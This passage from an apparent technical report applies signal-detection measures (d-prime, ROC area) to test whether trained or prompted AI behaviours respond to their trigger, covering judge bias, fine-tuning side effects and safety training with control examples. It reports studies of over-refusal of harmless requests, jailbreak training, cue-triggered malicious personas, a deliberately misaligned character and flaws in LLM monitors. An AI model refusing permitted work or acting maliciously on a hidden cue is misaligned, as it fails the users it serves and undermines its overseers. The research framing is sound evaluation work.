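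Neither correction can make up for missing evidence. Suppose a model gets 170 of 200 trigger cases right and raises no false alarms. The log-linear correction gives a d-prime of 3.36 if there were 50 controls, 3.84 if there were 200, and 4.32 if there were 1,000. The observed hit and false-alarm rates are the same in all three cases, so most of the difference in d-prime reflects the number of controls.

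When no control produces a false alarm, an upper bound on the true false-alarm rate is more informative than the observed rate of zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent controls is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Zero false alarms in 200 controls is therefore still compatible with a true rate of about 1.5%, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 controls with no false alarms.

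### When the trigger is rare

Half the prompts in the example contain a false premise, but real users may rarely write one. If 2% of their prompts did, 200 out of 10,000 would contain the trigger and 9,800 would not.

| In 10,000 real prompts | Appropriate corrections | Needless corrections | Share appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40 | 490 | about 8% |
| Model A | 190 | 6,860 | about 3% |
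| Model B | 170 | 1,176 | about 13% |

Even though model B did well on the test, about seven in eight of its objections to premises would be wrong. For half of them to be appropriate, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.7%. A test with 200 controls could barely confirm that rate, even if the model made no mistakes on them.

This calculation assumes that B objects to 12% of ordinary prompts, which is probably too high if many of the controls were look-alikes chosen to be difficult. If B objected to 12% of the look-alikes but only 1% of ordinary prompts, about 63% of its objections in use would be appropriate. The tester should therefore base the estimate on the false-alarm rate for ordinary prompts, ideally measured on a random sample of real ones.

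Overall accuracy is even less useful when triggers are rare, since a model that never corrected anyone would be right on 98% of these prompts. *GeoContext* (2026), which tests whether models confirm false claims about a location, rejects raw accuracy because a model that always answers no gets every control right. Its accuracy therefore depends on the proportion of controls the researchers chose.

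### Behaviours that come in degrees

A correction is either present or absent, but behaviours such as playfulness vary in degree, so the judge can rate them from 1 to 5. Using a single cutoff to count a behaviour as present can hide a habit. For example, if a model's control replies all move from 1 to 3 after training, a tester who counts only ratings of 4 or 5 as playful will find a false-alarm rate of zero both before and after, although every reply has become more playful.

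Using every possible cut is better. Counting only 5 as playful gives one pair of hit and false-alarm rates, counting 4 and 5 gives another, and a five-point scale gives four pairs in all. Plotting H against F for each pair traces the ROC curve. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen trigger reply has a higher rating than a randomly chosen control reply, with ties counting as half. An area of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. The tester can also use the ratings to check the assumption of equally wide curves. If it holds, the points on a plot of z(H) against z(F) should lie on a line with a slope of 1.

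Under the same assumptions as before, d-prime equals the square root of 2 times z of the area. *Represented but misread* (2026) calculates d-prime this way to score how well language models recognise text written by AI. Model B's d-prime of 2.21 corresponds to an area of 0.94, and model A's d-prime corresponds to an area of 0.79. The area doesn't show whether the whole scale has shifted, so the tester should also compare the average control rating with the starting model's.

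### Judging the replies

Language models now do most of this judging. The tester should not tell the judge which model wrote a reply or whether the prompt is a trigger case or a control, because either could reveal which verdict would be convenient. The judge often needs to read the prompt, which may give the condition away, so the tester should ask what the reply did rather than whether it was right. "Does the reply say that something the question assumes is untrue?" works for both kinds of case, but "Does the reply correctly challenge the false assumption?" does not, because a control has no false assumption. The tester can match the verdicts with the case labels afterwards.

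Even a blind judge makes mistakes. Suppose it recognises a share s of the replies that contain the behaviour, and correctly clears a share t of those that don't. The observed rate is then s times the true rate, plus (1 − t) times the share of replies without the behaviour. Rearranging this gives the correction that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

true rate = (observed rate + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

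If s and t are both 95%, correcting for the judge's errors raises model B's hit rate from 85% to about 89% and lowers its false-alarm rate from 12% to about 8%. The starting model's false-alarm rate falls from 5% to zero, so all ten of its recorded false alarms could be judge errors. As long as the judge errs equally often on trigger cases and controls, its mistakes shrink H minus F, which for model B falls from a true 81 points to an observed 73.

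To estimate s and t, the tester needs people to label a sample of the replies. The correction adds uncertainty, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cautions against applying it indiscriminately. The variance grows with 1/(s + t − 1)², so if the judge is right only 70% of the time on both kinds of reply, the margin of error is at least two and a half times as wide. The formula can also return a negative rate. A judge that treats two models differently is a bigger danger, because it can produce a difference where none exists.

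### A 33.9-point gain that disappeared

Sadasivan describes a case of this with unusual candour in a disposition-distillation study from April 2026. The study aimed to train small models to check their work, admit uncertainty and use feedback. Larger models wrote 1,085 training examples in four stages. One stage supplied warmth, another added rigour, a third criticised the result and the last combined everything. Sadasivan used these examples to fine-tune Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Claude Opus 4.6 then judged whether replies to 500 test cases handled uncertainty appropriately, and the trained model scored 33.9 points higher than its starting model. Its score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, also seemed to have doubled, from 14.6% to 29.9%. Sadasivan had drafted a paper around these results before a second check showed that both were wrong.

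In the first scoring, the judge's instructions differed between the two models and led the judge to treat hedging phrases from the training data as evidence of good calibration, whether or not the model had used them in the right place. A test without controls would have the same flaw. When Sadasivan rescored the same 500 cases with identical instructions and generation settings, the trained model scored 12.07 out of 25 and the starting model scored 12.39.

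The programming result came from cutting off replies after 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). With a limit of 1,024, the starting model solved 36.0% of the problems and the trained model 28.0%, so a gain of 15.3 points became a loss of 8. The paper attributes this change to the long reasoning that the trained model put before its code, but the lower limit seems to have mainly hurt the starting model, whose score rose by more than 21 points when the limit doubled, while the trained model's score fell by about 2.

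Sadasivan also tested whether the models could recover after a user told them that their first answer was wrong. The starting model recovered in 10.5% of cases and the trained model in 7.5%. The trained model had picked up phrases such as "let me reconsider" but not the ability to find a better answer, so a judge who looked only for the wording would have recorded an improvement. The drop is less certain than the lack of a gain, because a difference of three points could easily be chance even with 200 conversations per model. The 8-point fall in programming, measured on 164 problems, is not conclusive either.

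Some losses were larger. A version with 1.7 billion parameters fell from 83.5% to 67.7% on a coding evaluation. Sadasivan found that 89% of the larger models' example answers were essays, not code. After being trained to discuss French cooking, Gemma 4 E2B covered 37.9% of the required facts, down from 45.2%, even though the training answers contained the right information.

Gemma's hedging was already unselective before training. On 100 cooking questions, it sounded confident in 91.4% of its correct answers and 90.5% of its wrong ones. With a wrong answer treated as the trigger for hedging, Gemma's hit rate was 9.5%, its false-alarm rate 8.6% and its d-prime about 0.06. The paper calls this confidence a stylistic habit and attributes it to reinforcement learning from human feedback, but this cause is a guess because the paper did not test the model from before that reinforcement learning.

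Sadasivan then tried to make the model hedge only when it was likely to be wrong, using a simple classifier based on its internal activations. In cross-validation on 100 questions, the classifier separated right answers from wrong ones with an ROC area of 0.683, but on 193 new questions the area was 0.516, close to chance. Another model, SmolLM2, passed one of the study's numerical thresholds only because it answered so few questions correctly (9 of 193), which made that measure meaningless.

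The study has one author, and its five models range from 0.6 billion to about 2.3 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Larger models might learn more than the wording from the same kind of examples. The study covers two subjects, coding and French cooking, and did not include reward training. Most of the later results still depend on a language model as judge.

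## What prompting produces

Because a prompt can state the trigger in words, we might expect a prompted behaviour to be responsive, but it often isn't.

The instruction stays in the model's input on every turn. The model generates each word from all of that input, so a line about false premises can affect even the reply to a sound question or a request for a birthday poem. The model also has to judge for itself whether a premise is false and then act on that judgement, and it can fail at either step.

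### "Always", "when" and examples

A trait description without a condition is in effect an "always" instruction. Kao and Volkova, in *Evaluating LLM Alignment under Big Five Personality Prompting*, gave six models lines such as "You have High Extraversion" and then a personality survey. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored 5 out of 5 for extraversion. The survey can't show whether the same model would also be exuberant when someone asks it to check a sum.

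Developers can use "when" to limit a trait to certain situations, but sometimes they ask for the trait regardless of the situation. *Side Effects of Character Training* reproduces several constitutions, which are lists of statements describing a character. The mathematical constitution describes a model that expresses its enjoyment of patterns "when relevant", while the humorous one describes a model that uses levity "even when discussing serious or complex topics". A model that follows the humorous constitution and jokes about a serious subject is doing what the developer asked, so a tester who counts the joke as a false alarm has found a fault in the prompt rather than in the model's ability to follow it.

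If every in-context example shows a correction, the examples don't show when a correction is needed. Published tests of how often such one-sided examples cause false alarms are hard to find. A tester could measure this by running the same trigger and control cases with an "always" instruction, with a "when" instruction, with the one-sided examples, and with no instruction or examples.

### Traits on requests that don't call for them

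Researchers have rarely measured how often a trait from a system prompt appears in responses to neutral requests. The nearest evidence comes from tests of memory, a feature that stores facts about a user and adds them to the model's input in later conversations, so a stored preference for jokes works much like a line in a system prompt.

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models the memories of invented users and asked them to write formal messages, for example to a tax official or a loan officer. Each user had five style preferences, such as bold formatting, emojis or a humorous tone, and human annotators had decided which suited each message. The hit rate below is the share of suitable preferences that the model applied, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unsuitable ones. The second figure in each cell comes from a prompt that told the model to apply suitable preferences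 and suppress the others. The d-primes are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.7% → 84.9% | 86.5% → 12.8% | 0.11 → 2.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.9% → 84.8% | 53.0% → 14.0% | 1.10 → 2.10 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% → 84.8% | 61.2% → 40.7% | 0.87 → 1.27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.3% → 86.6% | 41.0% → 21.5% | 1.37 → 1.89 |

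Without the extra instruction, Gemini applied nearly everything it had in memory, and one model outside the table, a reasoning version of Qwen3, applied unsuitable preferences slightly more often than suitable ones. Adding the instruction helped all four models in the table, making them more selective and not just more reluctant to use preferences. Even with it, GPT-5.2 applied more than a fifth of the unsuitable preferences.

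The test is limited because every message is formal. It seems mainly to compare preferences that suit formal writing with preferences that don't, rather than one preference in two situations. Some hits may also occur without prompting, since a model might well use bold type anyway.

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) came closer to a minimal pair. Each of its 1,227 pairs keeps the preference and the request the same and changes only the situation. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market counter, with plenty of credit in the first version and only enough for the self-service urn in the second. In the second version, Claude Opus 5 correctly picked the urn's coffee when choosing from four prepared replies, but when it wrote its own answer, it began "Skip the urn" and recommended going to another shop later.

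This gap was general. GPT-6 Astra chose the reply that followed the preference in 71% of the situations where the preference fitted and 15% of those where it didn't. When it wrote its own answers to pairs of situations, one of each kind, it used the preference in both for 71% of the pairs. The eight models ranged from 71% to 92%. The percentages for written answers exclude pairs with a hedged answer, such as "X if you're alone, Y if you have company", and another language model classified whether each answer used the preference.

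Lu and colleagues also measured the starting rates by removing the memory. With the memory, Astra's average use of the preference, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 11 to 78 where the preference fitted and from 11 to 67 where it didn't. By this report's definitions, this change is mostly habitual.

The default prompt in this test already told models to use memories when relevant. Removing that clause changed the multiple-choice error rates by only a few points, probably because relevance is the wrong condition. A preference about coffee is relevant to any question about coffee, including one where the user can't afford it. A classifier checking for relevance marked the preference as relevant in both situations in 98.6% of pairs. A stricter prompt, which distinguished whether a preference is true from whether it applies, had more effect, cutting the share of pairs in which Astra used the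 preference both times from 71% to 54% and raising the share with two appropriate answers from 18% to 27%. The improvement in Yoon and colleagues' test was much larger, perhaps because recognising that a tax official won't want jokes is easier than working out what a wristband's credit will buy.

The presentation of the stored material may matter as well. In *RealCompanion* (2026), models received past conversation along with 120 questions that didn't need it. They used the past conversation in 60.8% of replies when a search had selected it and in 54.2% when it was the most recent. When both kinds had the same label and ordering, the rates were 50.8% and 59.2%. The uncertainty intervals for the last two figures overlap, so it isn't clear which kind leads to more unnecessary use.

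### Recognising the condition

A "when" instruction can work only as well as the model detects the condition. Clarifying questions are a good test, because a model told to ask when a question is ambiguous must first detect the ambiguity. Su and Cardie measured how often ten models asked for clarification without being told to. They gave the models each question twice, once alone and once with Wikipedia passages about it.

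| Share of replies asking for clarification | Unambiguous, no passages | Unambiguous, with passages | Ambiguous, no passages | Ambiguous, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5.4% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.8% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The other five models asked for clarification on at most 0.7% of the ambiguous questions. Models usually asked less often when given the passages, even if the question remained ambiguous. Haiku asked most often, but without passages it asked slightly more often on unambiguous questions than on ambiguous ones.

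The same models often labelled a question ambiguous when asked directly. GPT-4o did so for 80% of the ambiguous questions, and the paper concludes that models recognise ambiguity but don't show it. But GPT-4o also labelled 62% of the unambiguous questions ambiguous, which gives a d-prime of about 0.55. Some of those false alarms may be reasonable, since the dataset's labels assume that the reader has the passages. With the passages, its d-prime rose slightly, to about 0.68. GPT-4o could evidently distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones to some extent, but if it had asked for clarification whenever it labelled a question ambiguous, it would also have done so for many clear questions.

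The study reports how accurately models answered under a setting called "refuse_if_ambiguous", but not how often they asked when prompted to ask. Without passages, GPT-4.1 answered 52.0% of the ambiguous questions correctly under this setting, compared with 53.2% normally. If it had refused many of them, its accuracy should have fallen further, so the setting probably had little effect on this model. The models in the study are all older, and newer ones may follow such an instruction better.

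### Prompted and character-trained models

*Side Effects of Character Training* compares prompting with training for 11 characters, including loving, sarcastic, mathematical and deliberately misaligned ones. Both versions of each character start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The prompted version has a constitution in its system prompt, while the trained version learned through DPO to prefer a stronger model's in-character replies to the original model's.

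The scores come from EigenBench, a method in which models judge one another. Two models reply to the same moral dilemma, and a third decides which reply better fits a given constitution, or calls a tie. The judge isn't told which models wrote the replies. A statistical model combines many of these judgements into one score per model, giving more weight to judges that score well themselves. On the final scale, which resembles chess ratings, a tenfold difference in score equals 400 points.

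Training raised a model's score on its own constitution by 156 points on average, or about two and a half times the original model's score. Prompting worked well for humour, nonchalance, poeticism and sarcasm but poorly for the loving, mathematical and misaligned characters. According to the paper, prompting can have a similar effect to training, with somewhat stronger side effects.

A side effect here means a change in a trait other than the intended one. The detailed results are less one-sided than the summary. The sarcasm-trained model scored 140 points higher than the original on misalignment, above even the model trained to be misaligned, while the sarcasm prompt had no such effect. Training on any character except goodness lowered the goodness score, but several of the prompts raised it.

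The study can't show whether either method produces responsive behaviour, because it contains no trigger-free cases. Every scenario is a moral dilemma for an AI system, such as whether to hide unauthorised control of traffic signals. A model that is funny in all of them gets a high humour score, whether or not humour was welcome. This problem also affects the results for the mathematical character, where the trained model gained 223 points and the prompted one scored 26 points below the original. The paper suggests that some traits are harder to produce by prompting. But this character's constitution asks for mathematical enjoyment "when relevant", so the prompted model may have left it out because it wasn't relevant. That explanation is uncertain, because the loving prompt was also weak and had no such condition. Adding mathematics questions and ordinary requests would help to settle it.

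### Prompts as a switch for trained behaviour

Developers also use prompts to restrain behaviour learned in training, as OpenAI did when it told its coding tool Codex to avoid words for creatures. This works only if the instruction has a stronger effect on the model's output than the training does.

*Side Effects of Character Training* tested this by giving models trained to be loving, sarcastic or misaligned each of the three prompts. Training explained 78.5% of the variation in scores that the analysis attributed to either training or the prompt. For misalignment scores, however, the prompt explained 57.4%, and a loving prompt removed most of the misaligned model's bad behaviour. The calculation leaves out cases where a prompt works on one trained model but not on another, and anyone looking for a prompt that turns off a trained behaviour needs to know about those cases.

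Han (2026), in *Boundary Suppression Asymmetry in Post-trained Assistants*, studied the more ordinary problem of a model that keeps adding things nobody asked for. Han used exemplar training on the same 240 tasks to make three variants of Qwen2.5-1.5B. One learned to answer in proportion to the question, another to avoid saying too little, and the third to give the minimum sufficient answer. Each variant then answered 50 new prompts under three restraining instructions. The table gives the average length of the replies in Chinese characters.

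| Instruction | Proportionate variant | Expansive variant | Minimal variant | Expansive minus proportionate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be informative, but don't ramble | 23.4 | 33.8 | 28.7 | 10.3 (1.8 to 19.8) |
| Cover the request and no more | 22.2 | 40.4 | 27.3 | 18.2 (8.0 to 31.7) |
| Don't add help I didn't ask for | 24.1 | 28.6 | 27.0 | 4.5 (−0.5 to 9.8) |

The variants' reply lengths differed least when they were specifically told not to add unrequested help, and that difference could be chance. When told to cover the request and no more, the expansive variant wrote replies over 80% longer than the proportionate variant's. In one small supplementary test, the expansive variant wrote more when told to be minimal (87 characters) than when told to expand (75). The minimal variant wasn't the shortest under any of the three instructions, so its training had no clear benefit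 here.

Another of Han's tests measured how much an instruction shortened replies, which these averages don't show. The expansive variant of SmolLM2, a small English-language model, averaged 337 characters without a restraining instruction, 252 when told to keep the same information but compress it, and 118 when told to cut content, not far from the proportionate variant's 100. This suggests that the expansive variant's replies contained too much material rather than too many words. But on a larger, 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, cutting content worked no better than compressing it. The expansive variant's replies fell from 101 characters to 83 and 79 respectively, while the proportionate variant wrote about 30 under either instruction.

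The expansive variants were also less likely to stop once an answer was sufficient. Han gave the models a sufficient answer and let them continue. The small expansive Qwen variant stopped at once in 48 of 100 cases, compared with 62 for the proportionate one. For the 7-billion-parameter versions, the figures were 3 for the expansive variant and 49 for the proportionate one.

The variants' training examples differed in length as well as attitude, so the expansive variants may partly have learned to write long replies. The cause is therefore less certain, but a user who wants a short answer has the same problem either way. Some models are easier to change by prompting. Han asked six widely used models to leave out extra caveats. GPT-5.1 fully complied on 10 of 12 prompts, while the least compliant model did so on 4.

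More training worked better than any of the three restraining instructions in the table. After a further round of preference-style training towards minimal answers, the small expansive Qwen variant's replies averaged 14 characters under the first instruction and 13 under the second, though Han used only 12 prompts for each. These replies were shorter than the proportionate variant's, so the training may have replaced a habit of saying too much with one of saying very little.

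## What training on examples produces

Developers can state in a system prompt when a behaviour should apply, although the model may ignore that condition. When they train a model on examples, they usually don't state the condition, so the model has to infer it from the pattern of the examples or from what it already knew.

### The imitation loss

Training changes a model's weights so as to reduce a number called the loss. In exemplar training, the loss is high when the model gives the example replies a low probability. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the standard formula, which for one example is:

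loss = −[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Here x is the prompt, y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the example reply, and P is the probability the model assigns to each token after reading the prompt and the tokens before it. If the three tokens of a short reply have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is −log(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9), or about 1.02. Raising all three probabilities to 0.95 would reduce the loss to about 0.15.

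Every x in the formula is a prompt from the training set. If all the prompts are false-premise questions, the loss depends only on how the model answers them. A model that corrects false premises and accepts true ones can therefore have the same loss as a model that objects to every premise.

However, training also changes the model's replies in the control cases. The same weights produce the replies to both kinds of question, so a change that makes a correction more likely after "Which novel did Isaac Newton publish in 1687?" may also make one more likely after a question with no false premise, and the loss does not penalize this.

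Developers can fill the gap with a second term. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, use this form to teach refusals:

loss = α × (loss on harmful requests with refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests with ordinary answers)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the harmless requests drop out and only the trigger cases remain.

### A model with two numbers

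A toy model shows what happens to the control cases. Suppose the probability of an objection is

p = sigmoid(b + w·t)

where t is 1 if the premise is false and 0 if it is true, and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The number b sets how readily the model objects in general, and w sets how much more readily it objects to a false premise. At the start b = −3 and w = 0, so the model objects to about 5% of all questions, true or false.

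Training now uses only questions with false premises, each paired with an objection as the example reply. The loss is −log p. Its slope is −(1 − p) with respect to b and −t(1 − p) with respect to w. Because t is always 1, the two slopes are equal, and every training step raises b and w by the same amount. For the model to object to 95% of false premises, b + w has to rise from −3 to 2.94, and b and w each contribute half of the increase. This leaves b at about −0.03, so the model now objects to 49% of sound questions, although the training examples included none.

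Adding control examples, which have a true premise and a plain answer, changes this. They have t = 0, so w has no effect and the training step only lowers b, by an amount proportional to the current false-alarm rate. With equal numbers of control and false-premise examples, b at first rises almost as fast as w because there are few false alarms to correct. The false-alarm rate peaks at about 22%, when the model objects to 78% of false premises. At that point the downward push on b from the control examples matches the upward push from the false-premise examples, and b starts to fall.

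| Training examples in the toy model | b | w | Objects to false premises | Objects to true premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | −3.00 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| False premises only | −0.03 | 2.97 | 95% | 49% |
| Ten false premises for each true one | −0.28 | 3.22 | 95% | 43% |
| Equal numbers of each | −2.51 | 5.45 | 95% | 8% |

The last three rows show the model when it reaches 95%. Further training would lower the false-alarm rate in both rows with control examples, so a developer who stops as soon as the hit rate looks good may stop too early.

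The toy model starts out unable to distinguish false premises from true ones, whereas a real model can usually do so fairly well. One way to represent this ability is to have the toy model start out objecting to 60% of false premises and 3% of true ones. After training on false premises alone has raised the first rate to 95%, the model still objects to only about 10% of true premises.

The false-alarm rate also depends on how strongly the model registers the trigger. If a false premise gives t = 3 instead of 1, w rises three times as fast as b and is also multiplied by three in the sum. The general readiness b then supplies only a tenth of the rise, and the false-alarm rate ends at 8% without any control examples. If the model barely registers false premises (t = 0.3), the rate ends at 92%. Training only on trigger cases should therefore do the most harm when the trigger is hard to recognise,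 which is probably also when developers feel the most need for training.

### What fine-tuning changes inside the model

Some real fine-tuning seems to work largely by raising something like b. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied models that apply their training in ways the examples never showed. For instance, a model trained always to pick the riskier of two options may describe itself as a risk-taker. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. At each token, the add-on adds a vector (a list of numbers) to the model's activations, the values it computes internally.

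The researchers compared the vectors the add-on produced at 20 tokens of a training example with those it produced at 20 tokens of an unrelated description of the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of them lay along a single direction, so the add-on pushed the model along much the same line whether or not the text was related to its training. When the researchers replaced the add-on with one fixed, trained vector, the model did as well or better on every task except one that involved a hidden cue. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) later used a single added vector in the same way to recover a fine-tuned behaviour.

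Comparing the vectors' directions ignores their sizes, so the push could still be stronger on some texts than on others. In two of the tasks, the fixed vector was added only at particular code names in the prompt, so its use was already conditional on those names appearing.

The hidden-cue task shows that a constant vector doesn't have to produce a habitual behaviour. The model had to choose the risky option when the cue was present and the safe one otherwise. Wang and colleagues added the same vector at the same position whether or not the cue was present, and the model still chose correctly on nearly all new examples of the same kind. They tentatively suggest that the vector may change the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws information from earlier parts of its input, so that the model's choice changes only when the cue is present. Unlike the toy model's b, a constant added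 halfway through a network can alter how the later layers respond to the input. It may also matter that this training set contained examples of both behaviours, unlike one made up only of trigger cases.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues looked for similar constants in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They trained the 20 false-fact models themselves and took the rest from other researchers. They ran each model and its starting model on random web text and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. Adding a scaled-up copy of this difference to the fine-tuned model made it write about its training topic in response to many requests. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a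 model fine-tuned to express a love of cats wrote "a cozy cat coffee for the cat loving".

The researchers think this is a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns cake, a model can lower its loss a little by always being ready for cake. To test the idea, they reset the activations along this one direction to the starting model's values. Loss on the training documents rose in all three models they tried. Loss on ordinary web text fell in two of them, so the constant readiness had helped with the training material and hurt elsewhere. The third model, Gemma 3 1B, was harder to interpret because almost any such change disrupted it.

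They also tried mixing ordinary web text into 40,000 training documents. Adding one web text for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers of each, an AI agent that had worked out the broad topic of most models from their traces could no longer do so reliably. But the models also learned the intended false facts less well, and the loss was greatest in Llama 3.2 1B.

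These traces are internal, and Minder and colleagues say they are hard to see just by prompting the models. They support the idea that narrow training leaves a constant readiness, but they aren't false alarms, because a model can be slightly readier to talk about cake whatever web text it is given and still never mention it.

### Behaviour that spreads beyond its examples

Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, found that the effects of training did spread to the models' output. They had another language model write 1,000 everyday scenes, such as an invitation to a party, each with two healthy responses and two typical of depression. They then trained versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 to pick a depressive response every time. The models only had to give the number of their choice, so they never practised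 writing anything gloomy. Other versions were trained to pick either healthy responses or, for a similar set of scenes, suspicious ones.

After training, the models completed sentences such as "I feel…" without being told to play a character. The most likely next word was "grateful" for a healthy version, at 40%, and "tired" for a depressive version, at 8%, followed by "sad" and "nothing". The training scenes had contained no case where a gloomy choice was wrong, and the tone carried over to a task that looked quite different.

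The tone was more specific than general negativity. On questionnaires, the depressive Qwen model gave 88% of its probability to the depressive answers but only 26% to the paranoid ones. The suspicious version gave them 23% and 92%, respectively, and a version trained to choose anything negative gave them 82% and 66%.

The evidence is less clear on how far the tone spread to unrelated subjects. The researchers measured how much the depressive and healthy versions differed in their next-word probabilities, on a scale where 0 means no difference. For Qwen, the average difference was 0.23 on sentences about oneself and 0.10 on factual ones such as "The capital of France is…". The measure doesn't show which words became more likely, so the 0.10 may not reflect a gloomier tone. A version trained to choose at random scored 0.15 on the sentences about oneself, so some of the change may come from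 almost any training of this kind. Each average is also based on only ten sentences.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned two models on advice about a single subject, such as health, in which every reply was malicious, flattering or full of invented facts. The trait then appeared in the models' advice on other subjects, such as careers and car maintenance. Flattery and invention spread much more strongly than malice, perhaps because the models' earlier safety training worked against malice.

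Exemplar training doesn't always spread a behaviour this widely. The psychologically informed refusals described earlier mostly failed to carry over to general unsafe prompts. A single b that rises for every input is therefore too simple an explanation. How far a behaviour spreads probably depends on how similar the model's internal representation of a new prompt is to its representations of the training prompts.

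Even a training set with controls can leave gaps. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, trained Qwen3 models as classifiers, which read a conversation and answer a yes-or-no question about it. The training conversations included harmful requests about computer security and harmless ones, so the models had plenty of examples where the right answer was "no", but they still showed two faults.

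Martin and Roger describe two effects of training on examples, which they call overflowing and sticking. In their example of overflowing, a model trained to answer whether a conversation involved a cyberattack also began to say yes to conversations about chemical weapons and misinformation, as if the question had been about harm of any sort. In their example of sticking, a trained model kept saying yes to conversations about cyberattacks even when the question was "Is the user French?", which it had answered correctly before training.

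Both faults make sense given the training data, because control examples constrain a model only on the differences they include. The controls separated harmful security requests from harmless ones, but no example paired a chemical weapon with the answer "no", and the question never changed. A model could therefore do perfectly in training without using the question.

Further training on general instruction-following examples largely corrected both faults but made classification slightly worse. Standard tests might not have revealed the problem. A model trained on 42,000 of the security examples scored 0.856 on IFEval, a test of instruction following, compared with 0.854 before that training.

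### Control examples in the training set

Developers of safety training found early that they needed controls. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* recounts a 2023 report by Bianchi and colleagues that making about 5% of the training examples refusals was often enough for safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts. That rate is impressive, but it doesn't count refusals of harmless prompts.

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, measured behaviour both on trigger cases and on cases without the trigger. Their trigger cases were jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised as something else, such as role play. They collected jailbreaks that sometimes succeeded against Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained the model on its own safe replies to the hardest half. For another version, they added an equal number of look-alikes, which were harmless requests with the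 same elaborate framing, and paired them with the model's own helpful replies. They trained a further version only on plain harmless requests, to show the effect of fine-tuning itself.

| Training examples for Llama-3-8B | Harmful replies to jailbreaks | Refusals of look-alikes | Refusals of plain harmless requests | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% | 1.96 |
| Plain harmless requests | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% | 1.59 |
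| Hardest jailbreaks | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 1.05 |
| Hardest jailbreaks and look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% | 1.66 |
| Random jailbreaks and look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% | 1.94 |

When trained without harmless requests that look like jailbreaks, the model became very safe but refused five out of six such requests and nearly a third of plain harmless ones. Adding these look-alikes to the training data greatly reduced both refusal rates, even though none of the added examples was a plain request, but neither rate returned to its starting level.

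The d-primes calculated from the published rates are less encouraging. They are rough, because they count any harmless reply to a jailbreak as a hit, even if it isn't a refusal, and a refused look-alike as a false alarm. By this measure, training on jailbreaks alone made the model much worse at telling the two kinds of prompt apart, and the best mixture only brought it back to where it started. For a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, d-prime was 1.9 before training, 1.0 after training on the hardest jailbreaks alone, and 1.4 after training on either mixture. The training mostly moved the criterion, probably because the difference between a jailbreak and a close look-alike is faint, like t = 0.3 in the toy model. Llama 3 had also already been through safety training, so there was less left to learn.

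Su and colleagues had better results with equal numbers of the two kinds of example when the difference between them was obvious. They trained models on 500 examples in which a fixed cue such as "persona: evil" came before the request and the reply was malicious, and on 500 controls in which the same requests had no cue and a normal reply. Without the cue, the models were about as malicious as before training. In a separate test of 100 harmful instructions without the cue, the models with a planted trait still refused 92% to 97%. A fixed string is about the easiest condition for a model to detect, so we shouldn't expect 500 controls to work as well for false premises.

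The choice of controls can matter more than their number. Xue and colleagues use "refusal triggers" to mean the harmless parts of a harmful request, such as "Can you help me", which a model may wrongly learn to refuse. They had GPT-4o remove the harm from each request in the training set. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about getting documents out of a filing cabinet legally. A version of Llama 3 with most of its refusals removed refused 3.6% of these rewritten requests before training and 100% after training on refusals alone. It still refused 71% when the loss term for harmless examples had 80% of the weight.

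Xue and colleagues then used the cleaned-up requests as control examples. The table compares 248 of them with about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a widely used training set.

| Version of Llama 3 | Harmful requests not refused (SorryBench) | Ordinary requests refused (Koala) | School maths problems refused (GSM8K) | Hard look-alikes refused (OR-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85.7% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 16.8% |
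| Refusals and 22,000 general examples | 1.4% | 57.2% | 95.8% | 99.9% |
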